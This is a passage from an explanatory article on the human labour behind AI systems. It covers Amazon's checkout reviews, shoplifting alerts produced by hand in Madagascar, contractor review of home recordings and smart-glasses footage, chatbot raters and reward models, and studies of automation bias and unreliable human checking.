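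Amazon responded that the percentage of sales requiring human review had fallen since mid-2022. This didn't clear up the question, because that percentage is the other measure and Amazon gave no number for it.

Even on the careful reading, the review rate was 14 to 35 times the target. If each review took one minute, 1,000 sales would have required almost 12 hours of reviewing in mid-2022, compared with 20 to 50 minutes at the target rate. A cashier who spent a minute on each customer would have needed less than 17 hours to ring up the same sales.

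The claim spread widely in the spring of 2024, nearly a year after the original story. Theo Wayt, writing for The Information, then complained about online media's part in "spreading and distorting information". He explained that the original story was about a workforce in India of over 1,000 people in mid-2022, whose work included labelling footage to train the model and checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of people but acknowledged that they did both kinds of work. The figure of 1,000 therefore covers both and doesn't show how many people checked transactions.

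Amazon (2024) denied that the system relied on human reviewers watching from afar. The company wrote that its employees labelled real and computer-generated shopping data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This rules out a person in India following a shopper around the store and typing up the bill, which is how many people had understood the story, but not a person looking at a recorded clip and correcting a basket that the software had already put together. Amazon had acknowledged to The Information that employees validated some transactions, and it also wrote in its denial that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system needs high accuracy.

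Most likely, software put together the baskets and people corrected some of them. This is a live check if they made the corrections before the receipt was issued. The Bureau went further than the evidence when it said Amazon had "simply" outsourced the shop assistant's role to India, though a review rate of 700 per 1,000 could easily give that impression.

Amazon removed Just Walk Out from most of its Fresh supermarkets in 2024 and replaced it with a shopping cart that lets customers scan items themselves. An Amazon executive explained that people doing a large shop want to see the running total. In early 2026, the company said it would close all its Go and Fresh stores; Fortune (2026) counted 14 remaining Go stores.

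By 2024, Amazon had placed the technology in more than 140 locations belonging to other companies. By 2026, Amazon reported over 360 such locations in five countries, including hospitals and sports arenas, and had also put the system in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its own North American warehouses. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported another new site in September 2026. Amazon's announcement gives no review rate for any of these places. Most of the shops are small and sell few items per visit, so the software would probably need fewer reviews per sale than it did in supermarkets, even if it had not improved since 2022.

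### Shoplifting alerts and Madagascar

*The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar* (2023) traces the human work behind two other retail systems, a checkout terminal for canteens and an algorithm for detecting shoplifters. The French researchers Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups. They combined the interviews with research on both products to reconstruct how each was made from start to finish. They conclude that commercial AI of this sort moves labour to poorer countries and lengthens the chain of subcontractors, rather than replacing service jobs through automation.

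*Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes "smart" cameras in some French retail chains that were supposed to alert security guards automatically when a shopper seemed to be stealing. But workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, were doing the detection by hand.

The researchers call this an egregious case of impersonation. It would have been a live check if software had picked out a suspicious scene and someone in Antananarivo had confirmed it. The guard in France would have received the same alert either way, so he could not have told from it whether the software was doing anything.

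The case is part of a larger study by Tubaro and colleagues. Between 2020 and 2022, the team interviewed 215 people connected with data work in Madagascar, 180 of them workers, collected 294 questionnaires and observed four companies in the capital. Some workers with a good reputation on international platforms shared out tasks among relatives and friends, working in living rooms and cybercafes. The team saw preparation and impersonation in every kind of business, but verification only in formal companies with offices and contracts. They suggest that clients want closer control when the work is sensitive or has to meet a high standard. This explanation fits the checking of invoices, which contain bank details, better than the checking of salad photographs.

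In an article for The Conversation, members of the team describe correcting an automatic invoice reader as a typical example of data work, and report that most workers earned between €96 and €126 a month. These interviews are good evidence of how the chain works, but they can't show how many French shops used hand-made alerts, and the fieldwork is at least four years old.

Veesion, a start-up in Paris, sells a shoplifting detector whose alerts are checked live by the customer's own staff. According to The Next Web's *US shoplifting ‘epidemic’ sparks demand for French AI cameras* (2025), the software looks for gestures such as putting an item in a pocket. When it finds one, it sends a recording through an app to the shop owner or a security guard, who judges whether it was theft.

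Someone has to check these alerts because theft is rare. Suppose one visit in 200 involves theft, and the software catches 90 percent of thefts but wrongly flags 2 percent of honest visits. (These numbers are made up and don't reflect Veesion's accuracy.) In 10,000 visits there are 50 thefts, and the software flags 45 of them. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 honest visits, so 199 of the 244 alerts, or about 82 percent, are false. Because p is that high and a false alert could lead to an innocent person being accused, every alert should be checked under the threshold rule. Unflagged visits are left unchecked under the same rule, so nobody finds out about the five thefts among them.

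False alerts are a problem for Veesion. In an opinion on its product, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said it had not seen enough evidence that the benefit to shopkeepers outweighed the harm from a large number of false alerts. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, cites this opinion.

In the Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), a journalist describes a long investigation into Veesion and similar firms, based on CNIL documents obtained through an administrative records request and meetings in Madagascar with annotators who had worked on Veesion's software. The article describes the work that French AI companies send to Madagascar as data training, a preparatory step. It doesn't report that anyone there checked Veesion's alerts before guards received them, and the fact that the other system's alerts came from Antananarivo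 isn't evidence that anyone did.

The same article reports that France's highest administrative court found the technology illegal in June 2024. *French Parliament Approves Experimental AI Surveillance in Retail Stores* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that in February 2026 the legislature approved trials in shops.

Guards will probably remain part of such systems if Le Ludec and colleagues (2025) are right, in *Who makes the images legible?*, that automatic surveillance always needs human mediators. They studied one video system for shops and one for public spaces, from the data scientists who built them to the people who used them. Both relied on annotators to prepare the data and on video operators to interpret what the software flagged. The operators' judgement helped the systems cope with complicated situations in real time. Two systems are a small basis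 for such a general claim, but the base-rate arithmetic supports it for any event as rare as theft, at least until false alarms become much rarer.

### Flagged posts and faked refund claims

Online marketplaces use the same arrangement for text and pictures. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) describes a vendor, called Alamo in the study, whose largest client was an e-commerce corporation. The client's model flagged users' content as inappropriate, and Alamo's workers confirmed or corrected each decision. Some called the job "tough" because it often meant viewing disturbing images and reading violent language. Tubaro describes content moderation in general as a joint effort in which people train the algorithms, verify their performance and step in when they fall short.

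Here too, workers see only what the model flags. A worker at Alamo could clear a harmless post that the model had wrongly flagged, but would never see an offensive one that it had missed.

In a more recent example from China, some shoppers use generative AI to fake photographs of damaged goods and claim refunds. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) draws on the experience of merchants and platform workers who have to decide whether such photographs are real. One merchant said "we can only use AI to identify AI", and the study finds that detection software increasingly checks claims before a person does.

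Reviewers then look for things that real objects don't do. One merchant remembered a plastic phone case that had supposedly snapped neatly down the middle. Reviewers also check the data stored in the image file, which can show what device took the picture and when. If a worker finds a difficult or expensive claim suspicious, several colleagues examine the photograph too. This makes the check slower and more expensive, but under the threshold rule, a lower q is worth paying for when a lot of money is at stake.

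## Grading outputs after they are delivered

A reviewer who spots a faked photograph can stop the refund, but much of the other human checking of AI happens too late to help the customer. Suppose someone asks a smart speaker for a 15-minute pasta timer and it sets one for 50 minutes. The company may keep the recording, and weeks later a reviewer may listen to it, compare it with the software's transcript and correct "fifty" to "fifteen".

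This is after-the-fact grading, the kind of work J. did for six months, correcting a voice assistant's French transcripts. The company can add the correction to a count of errors to measure how often the assistant mishears numbers, or it can use the recording and the corrected transcript as a training example. A careful company doesn't use the same recording for both, because software usually does better on recordings it has trained on, which would make the error count too low.

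No customer is waiting for the reviewer, so the company doesn't need a night shift or spare staff for busy hours. It can also choose how much to check. If reviewers go through 400 randomly chosen requests and find 20 errors, the error rate is about 5 percent, give or take 2 percentage points. That holds whether the assistant handled 100,000 requests that day or 100 million. Detecting a small improvement takes a larger sample. To have a good chance of noticing that a new version has an error rate of 4 percent instead of 5, the company needs to grade around 6,700 requests for each version.

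Even at a very low review rate, reviewers can eventually hear requests from most customers. Suppose they hear 400 of every million requests, and a household makes ten requests a day. Over a year that is 3,650 requests, and the chance that a reviewer hears at least one of them is about 77 percent.

### Recordings from people's homes

The news reports that supported J.'s account began in April 2019, when Bloomberg revealed that an Amazon team was transcribing and annotating customers' commands to Alexa, the company's voice assistant. Reports of similar programs at Google and Apple followed. In October, *Amazon May Be Watching Your Cloud Cam Home Security Footage* (Drozdiak, Turner and Day, 2019) reported that dozens of Amazon workers in India and Romania reviewed clips from a $120 home security camera. The camera alerted its owner when something moved, but its software had trouble telling a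 burglar from a cat jumping on the sofa.

Five people who had worked on the program or knew it directly spoke to the reporters. At one point, some reviewers each annotated about 150 clips on a typical day. Most clips lasted 20 to 30 seconds, so a day's clips came to only about 50 to 75 minutes of footage. In a working day of seven and a half hours, a reviewer would have about three minutes per clip, while the reviewers of Amazon's warehouse videos took between 6 and 13 seconds. The Cloud Cam reviewers may have had more to mark in each clip, but no shopper or stock record depended on them finishing quickly.

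(Reviewers who decided that an alert was false were grading the camera's output, while those who noted that a clip contained a cat were labelling data. They may well have done both.)

An Amazon spokeswoman said the clips came from employees testing the camera and from owners who had sent them in to report a problem, such as a wrong alert. Three of the workers didn't know how Amazon selected the clips, but said they saw no obvious technical fault that would have made an owner send them in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a clip that set off a false alarm, such as one of paper rustling in a breeze, would look normal.

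Two of the people said the teams had seen clips that homeowners were unlikely to want to share, including, in rare cases, clips of people having sex. The spokeswoman didn't say why anyone would have submitted such a clip. An owner could have sent one in without watching it first, but that seems unlikely to explain many of them. Reviewers flagged these clips, and Amazon discarded them. The reviewers in India worked on a restricted floor without their phones, but one person told the reporters that some employees had still passed footage to people outside the team.

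The camera's terms of use allowed Amazon to process images, audio and video to improve its products, but did not explicitly state that people would be training its software.

Apple and Google paused their review of voice recordings that year. Amazon let Alexa users exclude their recordings from human review and changed its privacy policies to explain that people might listen. David Limp, who ran Amazon's Alexa and hardware teams, said he "would have been more transparent" about it if he could go back.

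### The recordings nobody meant to make

Many of the complaints were about accidental recordings. A voice assistant is supposed to start recording when it hears a phrase such as "Hey Siri", but it sometimes mistakes other speech for that phrase and records an unrelated conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that some accidental recordings from Siri, Apple's assistant, reached contractors around the world, who heard private conversations and confidential business.

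It is hard to measure how often a device records by mistake without invading someone's privacy. When the device starts recording, its software has already classified a sound as someone speaking to it, so a person has to listen to a random sample of recordings to count the mistakes, including recordings the device should never have made. A company could instead recruit volunteers who know that someone may listen, but they might behave differently, and their homes might not have the same televisions, accents and barking dogs as other homes.

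Siri users sued Apple on 7 August 2019, after the Guardian reported on the contractors, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025). They said users hadn't known that people as well as computers were reviewing the audio, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). The judge gave final approval to the $95 million settlement on 4 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). Payments began in January 2026, according to *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* on Open Class Actions, a website that tracks settlements, and Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019.

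The case against Google took even longer, from July 2019 until 13 October 2026, when a federal judge in San José approved a $68 million settlement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* covers two groups: people who bought a device made by Google, and users and members of their households whose communications Google Assistant recorded by mistake or Google disclosed to "any third-party review vendor". The period covered runs from May 2016 to March 2026. Google denied all the allegations, and the court never decided whether the company had done anything wrong.

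The settlement pays people much more for buying a speaker than for having a stranger listen to them. Under the notice, buyers get four points per device for up to three devices, while members of the privacy group get one point each. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports about 1.49 million claims, with expected payments of roughly $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for the privacy group.

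The buyers also had the stronger legal position, since the court had earlier allowed only them to proceed as a class. It refused to certify a class of people whose accidental recordings Google had kept, or a class of people whose recordings had reached a human reviewer. Unlike buyers, who may still have a receipt, users normally have no evidence of whether a reviewer heard them.

### Footage from smart glasses

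Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and an AI assistant that answers questions about whatever the wearer is looking at. In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Kenya were viewing footage from the glasses. They worked for Sama, the vendor whose offices Muldoon and colleagues visited in 2023. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes one contractor as saying, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies". Workers also described seeing credit card numbers. In one case, a pair of glasses left on a bedside table filmed the owner's partner, who had never agreed to it.

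Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, as its privacy policy states, and that it first filters the data to protect privacy. The lawsuit that followed alleges that the filter didn't always work and that some workers saw recognisable faces.

Accounts differ on how much choice the wearer had. Gioino describes the footage as coming from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video to work, and that users can't switch this off. It adds that Meta's terms allow the company to share this data with third parties. Both accounts can be true if Meta asks for consent to store voice recordings but treats a picture sent with a question as part of the service. Someone who declined to share recordings might then wrongly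 assume that nobody would see the pictures.

Most of the work these reports describe is preparation, such as naming the objects in a video so that a later model can recognise them. Meta's terms also allow review of a user's "interaction with AI", which can be "automated or manual". A person grades an output when they read a wearer's question, look at the picture and decide whether the assistant answered correctly.

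On 4 March, two people filed a class action against Meta and Luxottica, which makes the glasses. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that an amended complaint of 31 August added people who had never worn the glasses but had appeared in someone else's recording. Unlike a smart speaker's owner, they had no setting on their own phone that could have kept them out of the recording. Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them.

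MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reported further suits in September from users who say the glasses exposed intimate footage of them to paid reviewers abroad. In October, US senators asked Meta to explain how it was reducing privacy risks, according to Dent's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that regulators in Britain and Kenya had also opened investigations.

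Sama lost the work soon after the reports appeared, when Meta ended a major contract. In April, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November, the company was closing down and blaming lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). People may still be reviewing the footage, because a client can send the same work elsewhere.

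### Rating search results

A reviewer can usually correct a transcript because the speaker said specific words. Search results have no single right answer, so people rate them instead. One page may be exactly what the user wanted, another may be some help, and a third may be useless.

Suppose raters score pages from 0 to 3 for the search "renew passport". The current version of the search engine returns three pages with ratings of 3, 0 and 2, in that order. An experimental version returns the same pages in the order 3, 2, 0. The second order is better because users look at the top of the list first. To compare the two versions across thousands of searches, engineers need a number that is higher when better pages come first.

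A common choice is discounted cumulative gain. It divides each rating by the base-2 logarithm of the page's position plus one, and adds up the results. The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2, so the current version scores

3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4.00

and the experimental version scores

3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26

If the experimental version has a higher average rating over a large sample of searches, the company has a reason to release it. Used this way, the ratings measure the search engine without training it, and one rater's score doesn't change a page's ranking.

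Engineers can also reuse these ratings. If next month's version puts the same three pages in another order, they can calculate its score without asking anyone. They need a rater only when the new version finds a page that nobody has rated.

Chatbots write a new answer each time, so a rating of yesterday's answer doesn't directly show whether today's slightly different one is any good. Chatbot companies therefore need either a steady supply of new ratings or software that predicts what raters would say.

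### What a chatbot rater does

Outlier, a subsidiary of the data-labelling company Scale AI, recruits people to do this work from home. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of these contractors wrote questions for chatbots or judged the answers.

A new rater joins a project with a code name, such as Cabbage Patch or Jellyfish Rubrics, and usually learns its rules without pay. When a task appears, a timer starts. Depending on the project, the rater either writes the question or gets one written by someone else.

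Suppose the question is how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A recommends blotting the stain and using cold water and a mild detergent. Answer B is friendlier and has numbered steps, but one of them is to soak the jumper in chlorine bleach. The rater looks this up and finds that chlorine bleach destroys wool. They choose A and note that B contains a harmful factual error.

An Outlier worker in India described a similar job, which was to "analyze, validate, and compare two answers" from two AI models. John, who worked for Outlier from England before starting a PhD in literature, asked chatbots questions and judged whether the answers were correct, concise and suitable. Other workers looked for grammatical mistakes, violent content or advice that broke health and safety rules.

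Software may also check the rater's work. After an American teacher with a PhD had spent two hours reworking a document, the system flagged two problems to fix before the timer ran out. The teacher fixed one but could not work out what the other was, and risked going unpaid for the task.

In some projects, raters try to provoke harmful replies. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes lawsuits against Scale AI in which workers gave examples of subjects they had to raise with a chatbot, including "How to poison a person?" Scale AI wouldn't comment on the cases but acknowledged that some of its work involves sensitive content. It said it always warns workers beforehand and lets them stop at any time.

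The rater stands in for future users, so this work avoids the privacy problem of the home recordings as long as the questions don't come from real users' conversations.

Raters often don't know whose chatbot they are grading. Outlier has its raters sign confidentiality agreements, and one language specialist said it was "strictly forbidden to discuss our suspicions" about the client. AlgorithmWatch saw an internal document that lists Google as a client, and presumes the work was for Gemini, Google's chatbot. Some Outlier raters may have spent weeks grading Gemini without knowing it. The secrecy also makes their accounts hard to use as evidence about Google, because a worker who knows only the code name Cabbage Patch can't say which company wrote the instructions.

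### How comparisons train the next model

The company could count the raters' choices. If raters prefer answers from a new version of the chatbot to answers from the old one in 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons, the new version is probably an improvement. The company can also use the choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score meant to predict which answers raters will prefer.

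Under the usual formula, which goes back to work by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred by the rater. If one answer scores higher, the chance that the rater prefers it is 73 percent for a gap of one point, 88 percent for two and 95 percent for three. Only the gap matters, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same chance as scores of 104 and 103. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with a different scale.

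At first the reward model's scores are poor. Suppose it gives the gentle advice about the jumper (A) a score of 0.2 and the bleach advice (B) a score of 1.2, perhaps because it has learned to predict that raters prefer numbered steps. These scores imply a 27 percent chance that the rater will choose A. The rater does choose A, so the training procedure adjusts the reward model to score A higher and B lower.

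The size of the adjustment depends on how wrong the prediction was. In the standard procedure, it is proportional to the probability the reward model assigned to the other outcome, which here is 0.73. If the model had assigned A a probability of 0.95, that figure would have been 0.05 and the adjustment would have been very small.

This makes training efficient, but it also gives careless clicks a lot of influence. Suppose A is three points ahead and a rater chooses B by accident. The adjustment is proportional to 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a correct choice, so it takes about 20 correct choices to undo one slip. If raters slip 5 percent of the time on such pairs, the gap will settle at about 2.9 points, however bad the bleach advice is.

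Once the reward model predicts raters' choices fairly well, engineers use it to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No person reads most of these answers. A rater's choice between two ways of cleaning a jumper may therefore influence what the chatbot tells people about cleaning carpets and curtains or removing other stains.

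The method handles differences in taste poorly. If 60 percent of raters prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer long ones, the formula gives short answers a lead of only 0.4 points. But a chatbot trained to get the highest score from the reward model is still pushed towards short answers for everyone.

One click on answer A is therefore both verification and preparation, since it judges one model's output and gives the company a training example, "A is better than B", for the next model. An invoice correction can also serve both purposes, but it is worth paying for even if the company discards the data, whereas companies collect many chatbot ratings only for the data.

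### Checklists and specialists

A rater can find out in a minute that bleach destroys wool, but it's much harder to compare two answers about tax law or organic chemistry, especially if both sound confident. Dawn reports that as chatbots have improved, companies have needed more specialised knowledge to judge their answers in subjects such as maths, chemistry and less common languages.

One way to use a specialist's knowledge is to have them write a checklist, often called a rubric. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep part of a deposit because the paint has faded. A lawyer might decide that a good answer should do the following:

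- explain that landlords generally can't charge for normal wear (4 points)
- mention that the rules depend on where the tenant lives (3 points)
- explain how to dispute the deduction (2 points)
- not cite a law that doesn't exist (minus 5 points if it does)

An answer that explains normal wear and how to dispute the deduction, but invents a law, gets 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 point. An answer that covers the first two items and makes nothing up gets 7 out of a possible 9. A simple comparison would also have favoured the second answer, but the checklist shows what was wrong with the first. However, an answer can get full marks and still contain a serious mistake that the lawyer didn't think to list.

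Once the checklist exists, someone without legal training can apply most of it, and so can a language model. At $150 an hour, a lawyer who takes ten minutes to compare two answers costs $25 per comparison. If the same lawyer instead spends an hour on a checklist and a model uses it to grade 1,000 answers, the lawyer's work costs 15 cents per answer.

The model can also grade outputs first and leave only the doubtful cases to people, such as answers it marks differently on two attempts. This applies the confidence threshold to grades, and it likewise misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

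By 2026, recruiting specialists for this work had become a separate business. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that find people to train and evaluate models for clients such as OpenAI and Meta. The recruiters hire programmers, legal experts, investment bankers, media producers and journalists. Some of these workers have lost their jobs, and some are writers without enough work. Others do this in the evenings alongside a full-time job, or have just finished an advanced degree and can't find anything else.

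Advertised pay varies widely, and a specialist can be offered ten times as much as a general rater. John started at $15 an hour. In October 2025, according to Dawn, Outlier was offering $30 to $50 an hour to specialists in biology, Malay or writing code in Spanish. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour and more a year later. These figures come from different companies and jobs, and the last is near the top of the range, so they don't show how much pay changed over that year.

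Actual earnings can be much lower than the advertised rate. Over three months, John did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which brings $15 an hour down to $11.25. A language specialist in Portugal estimated that Outlier paid about $4 an hour, counting all the unpaid time. Earnings also depend on regular work, and an American student in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier sent tasks only once a week.

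## How reliable the human checks are

Companies that pay for human checks, whether a quarter of a penny for a warehouse clip or $25 for a lawyer's comparison, assume that a person who has seen an output has verified it. A small calculation shows how wrong that assumption can be.

Suppose software sends its doubtful invoices to a reviewer, and 40 percent of them contain a mistake. An attentive reviewer misses 5 percent of the mistakes and spoils 3 percent of the invoices that were already correct. The share still wrong afterwards is

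0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.038

or 3.8 percent. Now suppose the reviewer is behind on a daily target and accepts 30 percent of the queue unread. In that part of the queue, 40 percent of invoices stay wrong, so the total is

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.038 = 0.147

or 14.7 percent. Almost four times as many mistakes get through, yet the company's records look the same, since a person opened every invoice and pressed a button.

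Under the threshold rule, even an attentive reviewer makes the results worse if the software is accurate enough. With these error rates, review helps only when the software is wrong more than about 3.1 percent of the time.

### Test items and agreement scores

A company can check whether workers are paying attention by mixing in test items whose answers it already knows. *The Data-Production Dispositif*, by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, describes this practice on three platforms that recruit workers in Venezuela. The platforms' software also showed workers the same item twice to see if they repeated their answer, and compared their answers with those of other workers.

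Test items work well if they contain mistakes. The reviewer who skips 30 percent of the queue would miss about a third of planted mistakes, and would have less than a 2 percent chance of catching all of ten, compared with 60 percent for the attentive reviewer. But when the software was right, accepting its output without reading it gives the correct answer. On those items, the reviewer who skips would score 97.9 percent and the attentive one 97 percent. A company that picks its test items at random from the output of fairly accurate software will mostly reward skipping.

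Screening out careless workers is also expensive. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 online workers to judge whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, and had to discard the answers of 23. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 and were right more often, but there were too few of them to be sure of the difference.

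Many employers also set targets for accuracy and speed, as Amazon did for its warehouse reviewers. Speed is easier to enforce, because a manager can time a worker without knowing the right answer. At the two Indian centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied, clients controlled what the centres counted, which left workers little discretion.

When nobody knows the right answers, companies often measure how far reviewers agree. The raw figure can be misleading. Two reviewers who each accept 95 percent of outputs at random, without reading any, will agree 90.5 percent of the time. Agreement scores such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by asking how much of the remaining gap the reviewers closed. If they agree 92 percent of the time, the score is roughly

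(0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.16

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

A company can also give each item to three people and take the majority answer. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same item:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

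That is about 0.7 percent, a large improvement on 5 percent for the price of two extra checks.

Real mistakes are seldom independent. Suppose 3 percent of items are so confusing that every reviewer gets them wrong, and independent slips account for the rest of each reviewer's 5 percent error rate. The majority is then wrong on about 3.1 percent of items, more than four times as many as if all errors were independent. Yet the three reviewers agree unanimously on 94 percent of items instead of 86 percent, so a manager who looked only at agreement would think quality had improved.

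Reviewers nearly always see the same AI suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some participants saw labels suggested by a language model. They worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and accepted so many of the suggestions that the majority answers shifted towards the model's.

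The model scored higher when the researchers graded it against these majority answers. The themes were a matter of interpretation, so the new labels weren't necessarily worse, but a company that grades its AI this way is partly comparing the AI with itself. Test questions didn't reveal the effect of the suggestions, because people failed 11.6 percent of them overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't.

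### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to remain aware of this bias.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to invoice checking. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure labelled "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the kinds of mistakes that a real language model had made.

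Workers caught 82 percent of wrong digits and 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the written rules about what to count. Most workers (79 percent) rejected one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies report the emissions from their electricity.

Majority voting would catch more of the digit errors but fewer of the rule errors. If three independent reviewers each have an 82 percent chance of catching a mistake, a majority will catch it 91 percent of the time. If each has a 31 percent chance, a majority will catch it only 23 percent of the time.

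Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the rest, perhaps because the extra typing put them off. Their accuracy was no lower (68 percent, against 66 percent for the rest), because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

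(The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no effect on the other seven. Three tables may be too few to win or lose anyone's trust.)

Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made without one. Medical studies come closer to measuring that. They involve doctors rather than data workers, but the results are more worrying because doctors are highly trained.

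In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the suggestions were simulated, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

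AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a 2026 experiment in which ten readers went through 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71 percent of the cancers unaided and only 39 percent with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked slightly less closely at these images.

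When the AI raised a false alarm, however, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the cases, up from 21 percent when they read alone. Dismissing a box on an image seems to be easier than searching for something the software hasn't marked. If the same is true of invoices, a screen that highlights a doubtful total may make a reviewer less likely to notice a wrong account number further down.

### When it pays not to look

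Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, offer an explanation for poor checking that doesn't need any bias. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand or let an AI do it, and then chooses how much effort to spend on verification. More effort catches more mistakes, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before. If the worker finds a mistake, they redo the task by hand. The chance that a delegated task ends up right is

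a + (1 − a) × f × w

where a is the chance that the AI is right, f is the share of its mistakes that the worker catches, and w is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand. The worker weighs the benefit of success and the cost of failure against their own effort. The company usually has more to lose from a failure than the worker does, so the worker stops checking sooner than the company would like.

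An outsourced reviewer may have little financial reason to check carefully. Suppose 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the client notices one missed mistake in ten, and the worker's penalty is 50 cents. A careful look then saves the worker at most a quarter of a cent on average. If it takes ten seconds and the worker could otherwise earn $6 an hour, it costs them about 1.7 cents in lost earnings, so they would make more money by accepting everything. The incentive to check weakens further as the AI becomes more accurate, because a careful look is less likely to find a mistake.

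In the model, a small difference in skill can also lead to a large difference in behaviour. With the paper's example values, the AI is right 65 percent of the time, a worker doing the task by hand is right 75 percent of the time, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. If doing the task by hand takes 1.25 units of effort, a worker whose skill at spotting the AI's mistakes is 0.25 on the paper's scale does everything by hand. A worker with a skill of 0.26 gives everything to the AI, puts in 57 percent of the maximum checking effort and catches about 23 percent of its mistakes. The second worker is slightly better at checking but succeeds only 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the first.

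The switch is sudden because the benefit of delegating is the same for every task in this model, so a worker who gains from delegating one task gains from delegating them all. A better AI can also trigger it. A worker with a skill of only 0.1 does the tasks by hand when the AI is right 65 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 67 percent, that worker starts to accept all its output unread, and the success rate drops from 75 to 67 percent.

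Many outsourced reviewers can't choose to work by hand, because the software's answer is already on the screen. They can only decide how carefully to check it. In the part of the model that covers this case, people below a certain skill level don't check at all, and above that level effort rises gradually from zero as skill increases.

Nobody has tested these predictions directly. Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician's results from a set of chest X-ray readings. The clinician got 44.7 percent of cases fully right alone and 39.5 percent with the AI's output on view, while taking about a third less time. The AI alone got 36.8 percent. That looks like the pattern they describe, but the clinician's scores differ by only two cases out of 38. They present the analysis as an illustration of how to use the model.

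### Whose answer counts as right

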